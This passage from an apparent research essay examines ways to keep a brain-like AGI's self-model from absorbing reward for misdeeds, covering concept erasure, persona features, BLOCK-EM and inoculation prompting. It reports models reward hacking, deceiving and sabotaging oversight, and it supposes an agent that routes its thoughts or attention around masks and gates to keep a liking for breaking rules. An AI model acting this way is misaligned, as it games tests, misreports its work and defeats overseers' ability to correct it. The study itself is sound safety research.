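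For an AGI, the barred concept might be cutting corners and the useful quality speed. Suppose 80% of corner-cutting plans are quick, compared with 30% of honest ones, and the value function gives every quick plan an extra point. For the two groups to have equal average scores, it must then score corner-cutting plans half a point below honest plans of the same speed. The proof concerns medical privacy, where any such difference is a leak. An AGI's designers would welcome this difference, but they couldn't rely on it favouring honest plans. If speed adds much more value to corner-cutting plans than to honest ones, quick corner-cutting plans can outscore quick honest ones while the overall averages stay equal.

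The same paper offers an alternative that equalises the averages separately within each group, such as quick plans and slow plans. That seems a better target for an AGI, because the agent could like speed but, on average, couldn't like cutting corners for any reason beyond speed. Engineers would have to decide in advance which useful quality to protect, and label examples for both that quality and the barred concept.

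Checking whether an erasure has worked is also harder than it looks. In a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to hide the tubes, a detector that saw only the edited features did worse at finding them than a guess based on the diagnosis, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Engineers who tested a masked AGI only across all its thoughts together could likewise miss information that the mask had failed to hide.

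Engineers would also need a lot of labelled data. The guarantee is exact only for the examples used to fit the erasure. On new data, the squared size of the remaining difference grows with the number of features divided by the number of examples. With millions of features, they might need many millions of labelled thoughts, and the labels would go out of date as the world model changed.

### Readers that are not linear

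LEACE offers no guarantee against a non-linear value function, meaning one that does more than add up weighted features. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure against non-linear readers as a largely open problem, and its method assumes the features are fixed. Since then, the Obliviator method has resisted non-linear readers better than earlier methods, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) has derived a guarantee for features that are statistically independent of the concept. But erasure still conflicts with useful qualities, because the proof in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also covers independent features.

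Keeping the value function linear doesn't fully solve this, because the world model that supplies its features is not linear. Suppose half of all test runs pass, and the agent misreports half of the passes and half of the failures. Neither "the tests passed" nor "my report says they passed" alone indicates whether the agent lied. The two together determine it, but no weighted sum of them can separate the lies from the honest reports. If the world model later learns the non-linear feature "my report doesn't match the tests", the value function can separate them by putting a weight on that feature.

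A network might also learn to get around the constraint. The LEACE paper raises the possibility that training would lead a network to encode an erased concept non-linearly, but leaves the question open. In a brain-like AGI, the risk would depend partly on what trains the world model. If the world model is trained only to predict events, disguising the self-model does not improve its predictions. If reward prediction errors also shape its features, as they do in many deep reinforcement learning systems, learning will favour permitted features that carry the barred information whenever that information helps predict reward.

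Even if engineers keep the two kinds of learning separate, the value function still influences which thoughts persist. The agent might think of deleting a test as "breaking a rule" or as "clearing a blockage". If the mask bars the first description and the second has a positive weight, the second will tend to persist. The agent could then habitually think about its misdeeds in terms the mask doesn't cover, without intending to evade the mask.

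## What has happened when features behind a bad persona were blocked in language models?

Researchers have tried something similar to a read mask on language models, though nobody has tried one on a brain-like AGI. They found internal features that represent a bad character, stopped training from strengthening them, and checked whether bad behaviour still spread beyond the task the model was learning. The bad behaviour mostly didn't spread in short training runs, but it came back in longer ones.

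### Persona features

The clearest evidence that a persona drives emergent misalignment comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took copies of GPT-4o and fine-tuned each one, which means they trained it further, on wrong advice about a single subject. When someone asked the copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

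To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They picked the 1,000 features, from about 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They tested these by steering, which means adding a feature to the network's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the retrained copies behave better.

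The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Several others relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think the model learned these personas from its original training text. A bad persona makes bad car advice more likely, so training on bad car advice strengthens the persona. The persona then affects the model's other behaviour, which is very close to what happens when a self-model absorbs reward for misbehaviour.

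Bad training also weakens good features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, found that the feature whose activity fell most was associated with the model's usual helpful tone. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in every retrained model. The small model doesn't show this effect, because a feature that is inactive when reward arrives keeps its weight. If this happened in an AGI, blocking the bad self-descriptions wouldn't stop the good ones from weakening.

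Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text these personas might come from. They found similar features in four openly available models, and in one of them, turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and manipulation.

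But fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did, with up to about 10% of answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one, though they can't say whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference. If they're right, knowing a lot about villains is fairly harmless until the model treats one as itself. Byrnes's first-person problem depends on the same distinction, between "Alice deceives people" and "I deceive people".

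A model's description of itself can also differ from its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six narrow datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the legal version was given ten attempts at each test question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of them.

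A preliminary look inside these models suggested that they encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently. So if engineers designing a read mask chose which feature to block by asking an AGI what sort of agent it is, they might block the one behind its answers rather than the one behind its actions.

### BLOCK-EM

BLOCK-EM, a method that Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) published at the machine learning conference ICML, resembles a read mask. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted it to learn to give bad financial advice but stay well behaved on every other subject. In the terms of the small model, they wanted all the value to go to the act and none to the self-model.

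They first fine-tuned a copy of the model with no protection, which became broadly misaligned, and compared it with the original. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. They took the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most, and steered with each one to see whether it could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned copy behave. For the most promising features, they measured how large an effect each could have before more than 10% of the answers stopped making sense, and they kept the best 20.

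They then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty for moving those 20 features in the bad direction. Let z be a feature's activity in the model during training, and z₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is:

max(0, z − z₀)²

If the feature rises by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if it falls by 0.5, there is no penalty. For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ swap places. Training then minimises:

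total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss measures how badly the model reproduces the financial advice, and λ sets the strength of the blocking.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the blocking on 29 questions that they hadn't used to choose the features. Without blocking, 40% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. A λ of 1,000 cut the misaligned share to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. At the strongest setting, a λ of 100,000, only 2.8% of the answers were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent.

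A milder setting gave a better trade-off. The researchers blocked the same 20 features while fine-tuning the model in six other areas, including health advice, legal advice and computer code. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. So the features weren't specific to finance, which fits the idea of a shared persona.

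The choice of features mattered a lot. Blocking 20 random features did nothing, and blocking the 20 whose activity had changed most helped only partly, so many of the changes that accompany misalignment apparently don't cause it. Protection improved sharply once the researchers blocked about 13 of their chosen features. The three features they added just before that point did little when blocked alone, which suggests that the persona is spread over many features and that blocking one or two would achieve very little. A read mask aimed at a single feature like "I break rules when it pays" may therefore not protect much.

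### How the misalignment came back

All of those results come from one pass through the training examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong blocking. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of the answers were misaligned after two passes.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still blocked. Anyone who monitored only those features would have concluded that the method was still working.

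To test whether misalignment returned because the layers after layer 20 had learned to get around the block, the researchers froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones. Misalignment still returned. They also took a model that had become misaligned again and, as it wrote each word, replaced its activity at layer 20 with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, although the later layers were unchanged. The cause therefore had to be present at layer 20 or earlier.

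They then searched layer 20 again and found 20 more features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment. These were weaker than the first set, averaging 14% compared with 24% on a measure that combines the two effects. Blocking a larger set that included features from the second search kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. Most likely, the model had learned to use other features in the same part of the network for the same purpose, much as the proxy calculation for a read mask predicts.

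Repeatedly searching for features and blocking them might work for a while, but each search needs a misaligned model to compare with the original. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, a misaligned model was a file on a computer that they could study at leisure. An AGI that had become misaligned again might be much harder to study safely.

### Removing the persona, or supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), works even more like a read mask. It removes chosen concepts from the network's activity during training, so later layers can't learn to use them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. But it requires training a sparse autoencoder for each new model and interpreting its features, and nobody had tested it on a wider range of models.

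Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues (2025), does almost the reverse by adding the bad persona to the network's activity during training and removing it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this can work because the persona is already supplied from outside, so the model doesn't need to move towards it to fit the training data. Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about the light for a similar reason.

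Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried preventative steering in their six areas, and BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment at the same level of performance on the trained task. They didn't include concept ablation in the comparison. People who invent a method tend to get better results from it than from rival methods, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the test.

### Inoculation prompting

The simplest method, inoculation prompting, does not intervene inside the network. Developers add an instruction to each training example that asks for the bad behaviour, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. If a student hands in wrong answers because the teacher asked for them, you learn very little about the student's character. Similarly, the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour in the training examples, so the model can learn from them without its character changing.

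Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings. In one, every training example was code that passed the visible test by cheating. The model learned to cheat from these examples, but it cheated less when the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test. With two of the four instructions tried, it also wrote correct solutions more often than before the training. The method also reduced flattery in a maths task, rudeness in online arguments, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

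The method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

The small model roughly explains why inoculation works. Suppose two kinds of misdeed each earn a reward of 1, and a feature for "my overseers asked me to do this" is active in both cases. If the agent already expects a reward of 0.8 for following that instruction, the learning rule divides the remaining 0.2 among the active features, and the self-model feature gets a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.67 without the instruction. If the agent initially expects no reward for following the instruction, the self-model feature still gets 0.4.

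So an instruction should protect better if it already leads to the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found roughly this in four of the five cases they checked, where the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour beforehand and how well it inoculated was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction brought out any cheating beforehand, so this measure couldn't help them choose one, yet some instructions still worked. The small model also predicts that any new instruction would take some of the credit, but unrelated ones such as "Answer in English" protected poorly. The instruction's meaning therefore matters in a way that a weighted sum of separate features doesn't capture.

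Worryingly, by the same arithmetic, an untried misdeed can have a higher value when the instruction is present than it would have had without inoculation. In the example with an expected reward of 0.8, the instruction's own weight rises to 0.88, so the misdeed has a value of only 0.08 when the instruction is absent but 0.96 when it is present.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. In tests with that format, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most versions inoculated during training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character almost never did. When the test prompt included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often made the model call itself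 Hitler.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the inoculation instruction. With a different instruction, only prompts very similar to that instruction could bring out the persona. But similar problems appeared with insecure code, where a model instructed to be malicious during training later gave misaligned answers when its instructions merely described it as a truth-seeking AI.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones can similarly hide the problem from a developer who runs only standard tests. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, 25% were misaligned.

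Training a model on its own answers, rather than another model's, seems to reduce this problem. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation instruction 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers when it had learned from its own. Not every model benefited, but the result is mildly encouraging because a brain-like AGI would learn mainly from its own behaviour.

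### When the training signal is a reward

Most of these experiments trained models to copy examples, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn from reward. You might expect a reward to carry too little information to teach a whole character, since it is only a number, while an example specifies every word of a bad answer.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on one subject. The model became misaligned on other subjects too, and its written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. The researchers take this as a sign that the persona was already in the model and that reward only brought it out.

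Misalignment spread less widely when a model was rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks. That model showed no misalignment on the main test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active than before, a warning sign in the network's internal activity that the main test did not detect.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting substantially reduced that misalignment. This is probably the most relevant result for an AGI, because the developers could prevent much of the wider misalignment without fixing the faulty reward, by changing how the model interpreted the cheating.

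*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) repeats the basic finding in a simpler, openly available setup. Rewarded cheating again led to broader misalignment, and inoculation prompting again reduced it. The researchers also tested whether a belief could replace the instruction, by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents written to plant a belief that would stop the cheating from spreading. The model behaved as if it held the belief, but rewarded cheating still made it misaligned. The technique worked when it created a new association instead of overriding an old one.

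An AGI might sincerely agree that cheating in training doesn't reflect its character and still become the kind of agent that cheats, so telling it this may not protect it. An association that the designers put in place early, before the AGI has formed its own view of cheating, might protect it better.

A model may learn to misbehave even when misbehaviour earns no reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout prompted a model to cheat on coding tasks and kept only the honest solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions without the prompt to cheat, and it still became more likely to cheat.

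The reasoning that came before the answers may be the cause. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. Most of the traces looked innocent, so this may not be the full explanation. The experiment also used copying rather than reward. But the learning rule in Byrnes's account would allow the same effect, because it gives credit to whatever the agent is thinking when the reward arrives. If an AGI considers how to get past a test, then solves the problem honestly and earns a reward, the thought "I look for ways past the tests" gains value too.

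### How far the comparison holds

A language model learns its personas from a vast amount of human writing, in which people who write sabotaged code also tend to be bad in other ways. A brain-like AGI's world model would start out almost empty. Unless the AGI read a lot of fiction, it might have no existing concept of a villain that links deleting a test with wanting to rule the world, so rewarding it for cheating might encourage only similar acts. But it would probably read a great deal, since people would want it to know what humans know.

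The larger difference is that a language model has no separate value function. The same network represents the bad persona and acts on it, so BLOCK-EM had to suppress the features, and continued training could develop others to replace them. A read mask would leave the features unchanged, so if the AGI's world model learned purely by predicting events, the mask might stay effective for longer than BLOCK-EM did.

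It would still have to cope with the substitutes that already existed, and with far more training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model lost most of its protection at a λ of 3,000 after only two passes through 5,900 examples, while a brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran.

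## Can attention decide which features receive credit?

A read mask stops a self-model feature from affecting any plan's score. Engineers could instead leave the feature readable and limit how much value it can gain from each reward. When the agent deletes a failing test and gets away with it, most of the credit would then go to "delete the failing test" and very little to "I break rules when it benefits me".

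Brains may already use attention in a similar way. Neuroscientists have proposed learning rules in which attention determines which connections can change, and experiments suggest that people learn mostly about what they attend to.

### Attention-gated reinforcement learning

*Attention-gated reinforcement learning of internal representations for classification* (Roelfsema and Van Ooyen, 2005) proposes a way for a network with several layers to learn from reward. The reward prediction error is a single number sent to the whole network, so it doesn't show which units were responsible for the outcome. In the proposed rule, AGREL, the output layer sends a signal back from the chosen action, and only the units that mattered for that choice can learn. In simulations of sorting inputs into categories, the network learned as efficiently as one trained on the correct answers.

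Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema (2018), in *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain*, write the rule as a product of several factors. With the learning rate included, it is:

Δwᵢⱼ = α × d × preᵢ × postⱼ × fbⱼ

Δwᵢⱼ is the change in the connection from unit i to unit j, α is the learning rate and d is the reward prediction error. The terms preᵢ and postⱼ depend on how active the sending and receiving units are. The last term, fbⱼ, is the amount of feedback that reaches unit j from the chosen action. If any of these factors is zero, the connection does not change.

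Suppose a network classifies a picture as "cat". Two units in the layer below are equally active, but one connects to "cat" with a strength of 0.8 and the other with a strength of 0.1. Each receives feedback in proportion to that strength, so the connections leading into the first unit change eight times as much as those leading into the second. A unit that connects only to "dog" gets no feedback, so its incoming connections don't change.

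Pozzi and colleagues extended the rule to deeper networks by passing the feedback down from layer to layer. They showed that the extended rule matches backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, applied only to the chosen output. On three standard image datasets, one with 100 categories, it performed about as well as ordinary backpropagation but needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as many passes through the images.

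*How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, by Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema, further extends this approach to tasks that require memory. In its model, feedback leaves a temporary tag on the responsible connections, and a prediction error that arrives later changes the tagged ones. In *Multi-timescale memory dynamics in a reinforcement learning network with attention-gated memory*, Martinolli, Gerstner and Gilra (2017) found that this model failed at some tasks where it had to remember one thing for a long time while repeatedly replacing another. They solved this by letting the contents of half its memory units fade.

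Tags would matter for a brain-like AGI because they allow thoughts to receive credit for later rewards. If the agent thinks "I'm the kind of agent that would do this" while planning a misdeed, a tag could keep that thought eligible for credit until the reward arrives.

Whether the brain learns this way is uncertain. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, suggests that feedback combined with chemical signals such as dopamine could solve the credit assignment problem, but says the brain's precise learning rule remains unknown.

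### Why the original rule doesn't protect the self-model

AGREL would not change how credit is assigned in a value function that is a single weighted sum. In the last layer of the network, each connection to the chosen action changes in proportion to the prediction error and the activity of the sending unit, which is also the learning rule in the small model. The feedback makes a difference only in the layers below, and Byrnes's value function has none. The act and the self-description would still split the credit evenly.

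In a value function with more layers, the feedback might even make absorption worse. Rombouts and colleagues explain that the units that gave the chosen action the strongest input also get the strongest feedback, because the rule treats them as responsible for the outcome. If the agent deleted the test partly because it likes being a rule-breaker, then the self-model feature was partly responsible, so the feedback could direct credit to it.

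Suppose engineers set each feature's gate to that feature's share of the chosen plan's score. An agent that has absorbed some reward for past misdeeds now switches off the log for the first time. The feature for that act has a weight of 0, so all of the plan's score comes from "I break rules when it pays", and that feature would get all of the credit. Its gate would therefore be most open when spillover had led to a new kind of misdeed.

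So the gate should depend on what a feature represents, whether or not the feature influenced the choice. *Joint encoding of "what" and "when" predictions through error-modulated plasticity* (Yamada and Chao, 2025) describes a simulated network of 1,000 artificial neurons that learns when to expect each of two signals. Once one signal arrives, a hand-designed gate allows learning about its timing and blocks learning about the other signal until the trial ends. This gating is simple to program, but telling two known signals apart is much easier than recognising every feature that describes an agent's character.

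### Attention and learning in people

People seem to limit which features receive credit, even when they value an object by adding up its separate features. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) had people choose between objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one dimension predicted reward at any time, and participants had to find out which. Brain scans suggested that a brain network that controls attention helps select the dimension to learn about.

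That experiment had to infer attention from people's choices, but Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) measured it directly in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*. On each trial, 25 participants chose between three items, each made up of a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game of 25 trials, only one category mattered. If it was tools, for instance, the item with the wrench might earn points 75% of the time, and each of the other two 25% of the time. The researchers tracked where participants looked and used brain scans to estimate how strongly they were processing each category.

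They then compared four models of how people learn. All four add up the values of an item's features, as Byrnes's value function does. In the most complete model, the share of attention φᵢ that each feature receives affects both the sum and the learning:

V = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + φ₃w₃

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × d × φᵢ

If someone gives 80% of their attention to the tool and 10% each to the face and the landmark, the tool's value changes eight times as much as the face's or the landmark's. The model that used attention in both learning and choice predicted choices better than models that left it out of one or both for 21 of the 25 participants. Its predictions were also the closest match to activity in brain areas that track value and prediction errors.

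This is good evidence that human learning includes something like a credit gate. But the experiment measured attention without controlling it, so something else could have affected both attention and learning. Faces and wrenches are also much simpler than the idea of oneself as a rule-breaker, and all the features were visible.

### Who caused the outcome?

People's beliefs about causes also change how much they learn. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui et al., 2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, in which people chose between two gold mines and received either gold or worthless rocks. The researchers varied the behaviour of hidden agents that could interfere with the results. People learned less from an outcome when they could attribute it to a hidden agent. Someone who thinks an agent swapped their gold for rocks has little reason to think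 worse of the mine.

A follow-up, *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, examines how the brain's reward circuits make the same distinction between outcomes caused by one's own actions and those caused by something else.

An AGI might similarly attribute its reward for deleting a test to a faulty checker. This belief would work a little like an inoculation prompt, but it would reduce the credit for everything the agent did, so the act and the self-description would still receive equal shares of a smaller total. To protect the self-model in particular, the belief would have to be about character, such as "this reward came from the checker, and it has nothing to do with what I'm like". Dorfman and colleagues did not test such beliefs.

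### A gate on the self-model

The simplest design uses a fixed credit gate, which multiplies every change to a self-model feature's weight by a fixed number g between 0 and 1. The weights of features of the act and the situation change at the normal rate.

As in the small model, n counts the rewarded kinds of misdeed, and a and s are the final weights on each act and on the self-model feature. Learning again stops when:

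a + s = 1

The self-model feature still learns from all n misdeeds, but only g times as much as the acts do:

s = g × n × a

Together these give a = 1/(1 + ng). The value of an untried misdeed is s, so:

spillover = ng/(1 + ng)

| Kinds of misdeed rewarded | No gate | g = 0.5 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
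| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A gate of 0.1 works well at first. After two kinds of misdeed, switching off the log has a value of 0.17, below the 0.6 for leaving it on. But after 20 kinds, switching it off has a value of 0.67, so the agent does so. The self-model feature learns only a little from each misdeed, but these small amounts add up. In effect, with a gate of 0.1, it takes ten kinds of misdeed to do the damage that one would do without a gate.

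The order of learning matters too. Spillover passes 0.6 at the tenth kind of misdeed if the agent fully learns each one before dropping it and moving on to another, but only at the sixteenth if it keeps repeating them all.

Proxy features weaken the gate further because they learn at full speed unless engineers gate them too. If one ungated proxy is half active during every misdeed, g + 0.25 replaces g in the formula. Spillover after two kinds of misdeed then rises from 0.17 to 0.41, so more of it comes through the proxy than through the gated feature.

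Copying human attention too closely would also be a mistake. In Leong and colleagues' best model, a neglected feature has less influence on both choice and learning. Suppose an AGI works the same way and gives its self-description an attention of 0.1 whenever it misbehaves. The self-description then contributes little to predicting the reward, so its weight has to grow large before the errors stop. If the agent later gives the self-description full attention while considering the log, an untried misdeed has a value of 0.91 after ten kinds of misdeed, exactly as it would with no gate. After 20 kinds, the value is 1.67, much worse than with no gate.

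Engineers should therefore use attention to gate learning but not scoring. The two processes may be partly separate in people too. Leong and colleagues found that where participants looked before choosing was related, but not identical, to where they looked when the result appeared. A model that used both measures predicted choices slightly better than one that used a single measure for the whole trial.

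Finally, a gate also helps preserve what the self-model feature has already learned, including bad values. Suppose an agent without a gate has fully learned two kinds of misdeed, so its self-model feature has a weight of 0.67. Engineers then install a gate of 0.1 and fix the loopholes, so that neither misdeed earns any reward. The agent learns to stop committing those two misdeeds, but its self-model weight falls only to 0.5, because the weights on the two acts absorb most of the negative prediction error and end up at −0.5 each. The agent therefore still assigns a value of 0.5 to a misdeed it has never tried. Without the gate, the same experience would have returned the self-model weight to 0.

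Engineers could open the gate for losses and keep it nearly closed for gains, but they would have to do this only for undesirable self-descriptions. If they did it for all self-descriptions, ordinary ups and downs in reward would gradually make the agent dislike its good traits as well.

### Attention as a way round the gate

A fixed gate requires engineers to find and label the self-model features, which raises the same difficulties as a read mask. The AGI's own attention could make this labelling unnecessary if it stayed on the task and off the self while rewards came in, but attention also learns from reward, so it may not stay there.

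Leong and colleagues found that on 61% of trials, people attended most to the category containing the most valuable feature. This rose to 72% when their attention was strongly focused. Participants were also more likely to shift their attention after several choices that earned nothing. A model in which attention follows learned value better explained where they looked than did models based on recent rewards or recent choices.

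There is also evidence that value can cause the shift. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), 33 people learned which fruit each of several cartoon characters preferred. The answer depended on two of the characters' three visual features, and people who learned quickly relied more on those two. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded people when their brain activity matched the pattern for one feature, which led those people to base their decisions on a simpler, more abstract version of the task. *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making* likewise concludes that the brain uses reward to learn what to look for.

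If an AGI's attention worked like this, the agent would attend more to "I break rules when it pays" once that feature had some value, and the feature would absorb more of the next reward. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gate starts at 0.1 and opens linearly with the self-model weight, until it is fully open at a weight of 1. The agent learns one kind of misdeed at a time, and the gate adjusts after each. The self-model weight reaches 0.6 after four kinds of misdeed, whereas it would take ten if the gate stayed at 0.1.

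People can also direct their attention on purpose, or let others direct it. Leong and colleagues cite an experiment in which drawing people's attention to how healthy foods were made them more likely to choose healthy options. An AGI that could direct its attention could influence its own credit assignment, for example by thinking about its character when a misdeed succeeded and about the details of the code when one failed.

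Suppose the agent has learned a misdeed with the gate fully open, so the act and the self-model feature each have a weight of 0.5. Overseers then close the loophole, and the misdeed stops producing reward. If the agent keeps thinking of itself as a rule-breaker while it learns this, both weights fall to 0. If it turns its attention away from that thought, so that the gate drops to 0.1, the self-model weight falls only to 0.41. The agent then learns that this trick no longer works but keeps about four-fifths of its liking for breaking rules.

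An agent might do this deliberately, since it can have reasons to protect its own desires. But it doesn't have to plan this, because thoughts that score badly are replaced by others. "My rule-breaking got me nowhere" is an unpleasant thought for an agent that likes being a rule-breaker, so the thought may not last long enough to receive its share of the blame. Beliefs about causes could have the same effect, since an agent that credited successes to its own cunning and blamed failures on bad luck would learn about itself mostly from the successes.

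Engineers could block the direct route by keeping the gate fixed, so that attention can't open or close it. The agent would still influence which features were active when a reward arrived, and an inactive feature isn't updated, however its gate is set. To catch this, overseers could check whether self-model features tend to be less active after failures than after successes. This comparison is fairly simple if they have already found the features.

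### What the gate slows down

A gate on the whole self-model would also reduce the credit that good traits and useful skills receive. Suppose an agent has earned reward for fixing ten kinds of bug, with "I'm good at finding bugs" active each time. Without a gate, it would value an attempt at an eleventh kind at 0.91, but with a gate of 0.1, it would value the attempt at only 0.5. If leaving the bug for someone else has a value of 0.6, the gated agent leaves it, even though it could probably have fixed it.

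The delay is longest when the self-model feature is the only one that predicts the reward. This happens, for example, when careful work is always rewarded but the tasks have almost nothing else in common. At a learning rate of 0.1, "I work carefully" takes 22 rewards to reach 90% of its full value without a gate, and 230 with a gate of 0.1.

The agent would still learn what it can do, because the gate applies only to the value function. If its gripper became unreliable, its world model could update at full speed, and plans that relied on the gripper would lose value straight away. The agent would be slower to learn whether to like using an ability for its own sake.

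A network can adapt well even when learning is restricted to part of it. For a decoder that turns brain signals into movements, Zhou and Basu (2025) compared a version of AGREL that updates every layer with a simpler method that updates only the last. In tests where the decoder had to adapt to disturbances, both methods reached their targets in similar times, but the simpler one needed 99% fewer multiply-and-add operations during training. The earlier layers could probably stay fixed because they already worked well. An AGI's self-model might be harder to keep fixed, because the agent's abilities would keep changing.

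Attention can speed up learning. In Leong and colleagues' task, attending only to tools reduces the possibilities to learn about from 27 combinations of face, landmark and tool to three. If an AGI's rewards depend on the details of what it did, directing credit to those details should help it learn.

Engineers could reduce this drawback by gating only features that describe character, not those that describe abilities or the body. They would still have to decide whether to gate mixed features like "I can get past the checks". A wrong decision does less harm with a gate than with a mask, because a feature gated by mistake learns slowly instead of not at all.

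## What does freezing part of the self-model protect?

A credit gate of 0 stops a feature's value from changing. Engineers might want this for the feature "I break rules when it pays", since even a gate of 0.1 lets small amounts of credit add up. But "freezing the self-model" could mean freezing how the world model represents the agent, freezing the value attached to that representation, or stopping the agent from learning any new values.

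### Three things to freeze

The agent in the small model earns rewards by deleting tests and making up figures. If engineers freeze nothing, each act ends up with a weight of 1/3 and the self-model feature with a weight of 2/3.

If the engineers freeze only the representation, the same situations always activate the feature "I break rules when it pays", but that feature can still absorb reward. The value function still takes it as input, and its weight can still change, so the weight climbs to 2/3 as before. The freeze does give the engineers a fixed target, because any label, mask or gate they attach to the feature stays attached to the same thing.

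Freezing the value at 0 instead works like a read mask, so nothing spills over. But engineers can also freeze it at a nonzero number.

The effect of freezing all value learning depends on when it happens. An agent frozen before the first misdeed doesn't like cheating, but it also can't learn to like anything new. If the freeze comes after both misdeeds, the agent keeps the harmful changes they made to its values.

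| What engineers freeze | Weight on each act | Weight on the self-model feature | Value of an untried misdeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The representation only | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The self-model feature's value, at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The self-model feature's value, at −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All values, before any misdeed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All values, after both misdeeds | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

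### A built-in dislike

Freezing the value at −0.5 looks like the best option in the table. An untried misdeed starts out unattractive, so the agent is less likely to try it and discover that it brings reward.

Once a misdeed does pay, though, the dislike stops working for that misdeed. The weight on the act rises until the total matches the reward:

a − 0.5 = 1

So a = 1.5, and the agent values the misdeed at 1, just as it would with no dislike. At a learning rate of 0.1, four rewarded deletions are enough to give the thought "I'm going to delete this test" a positive value.

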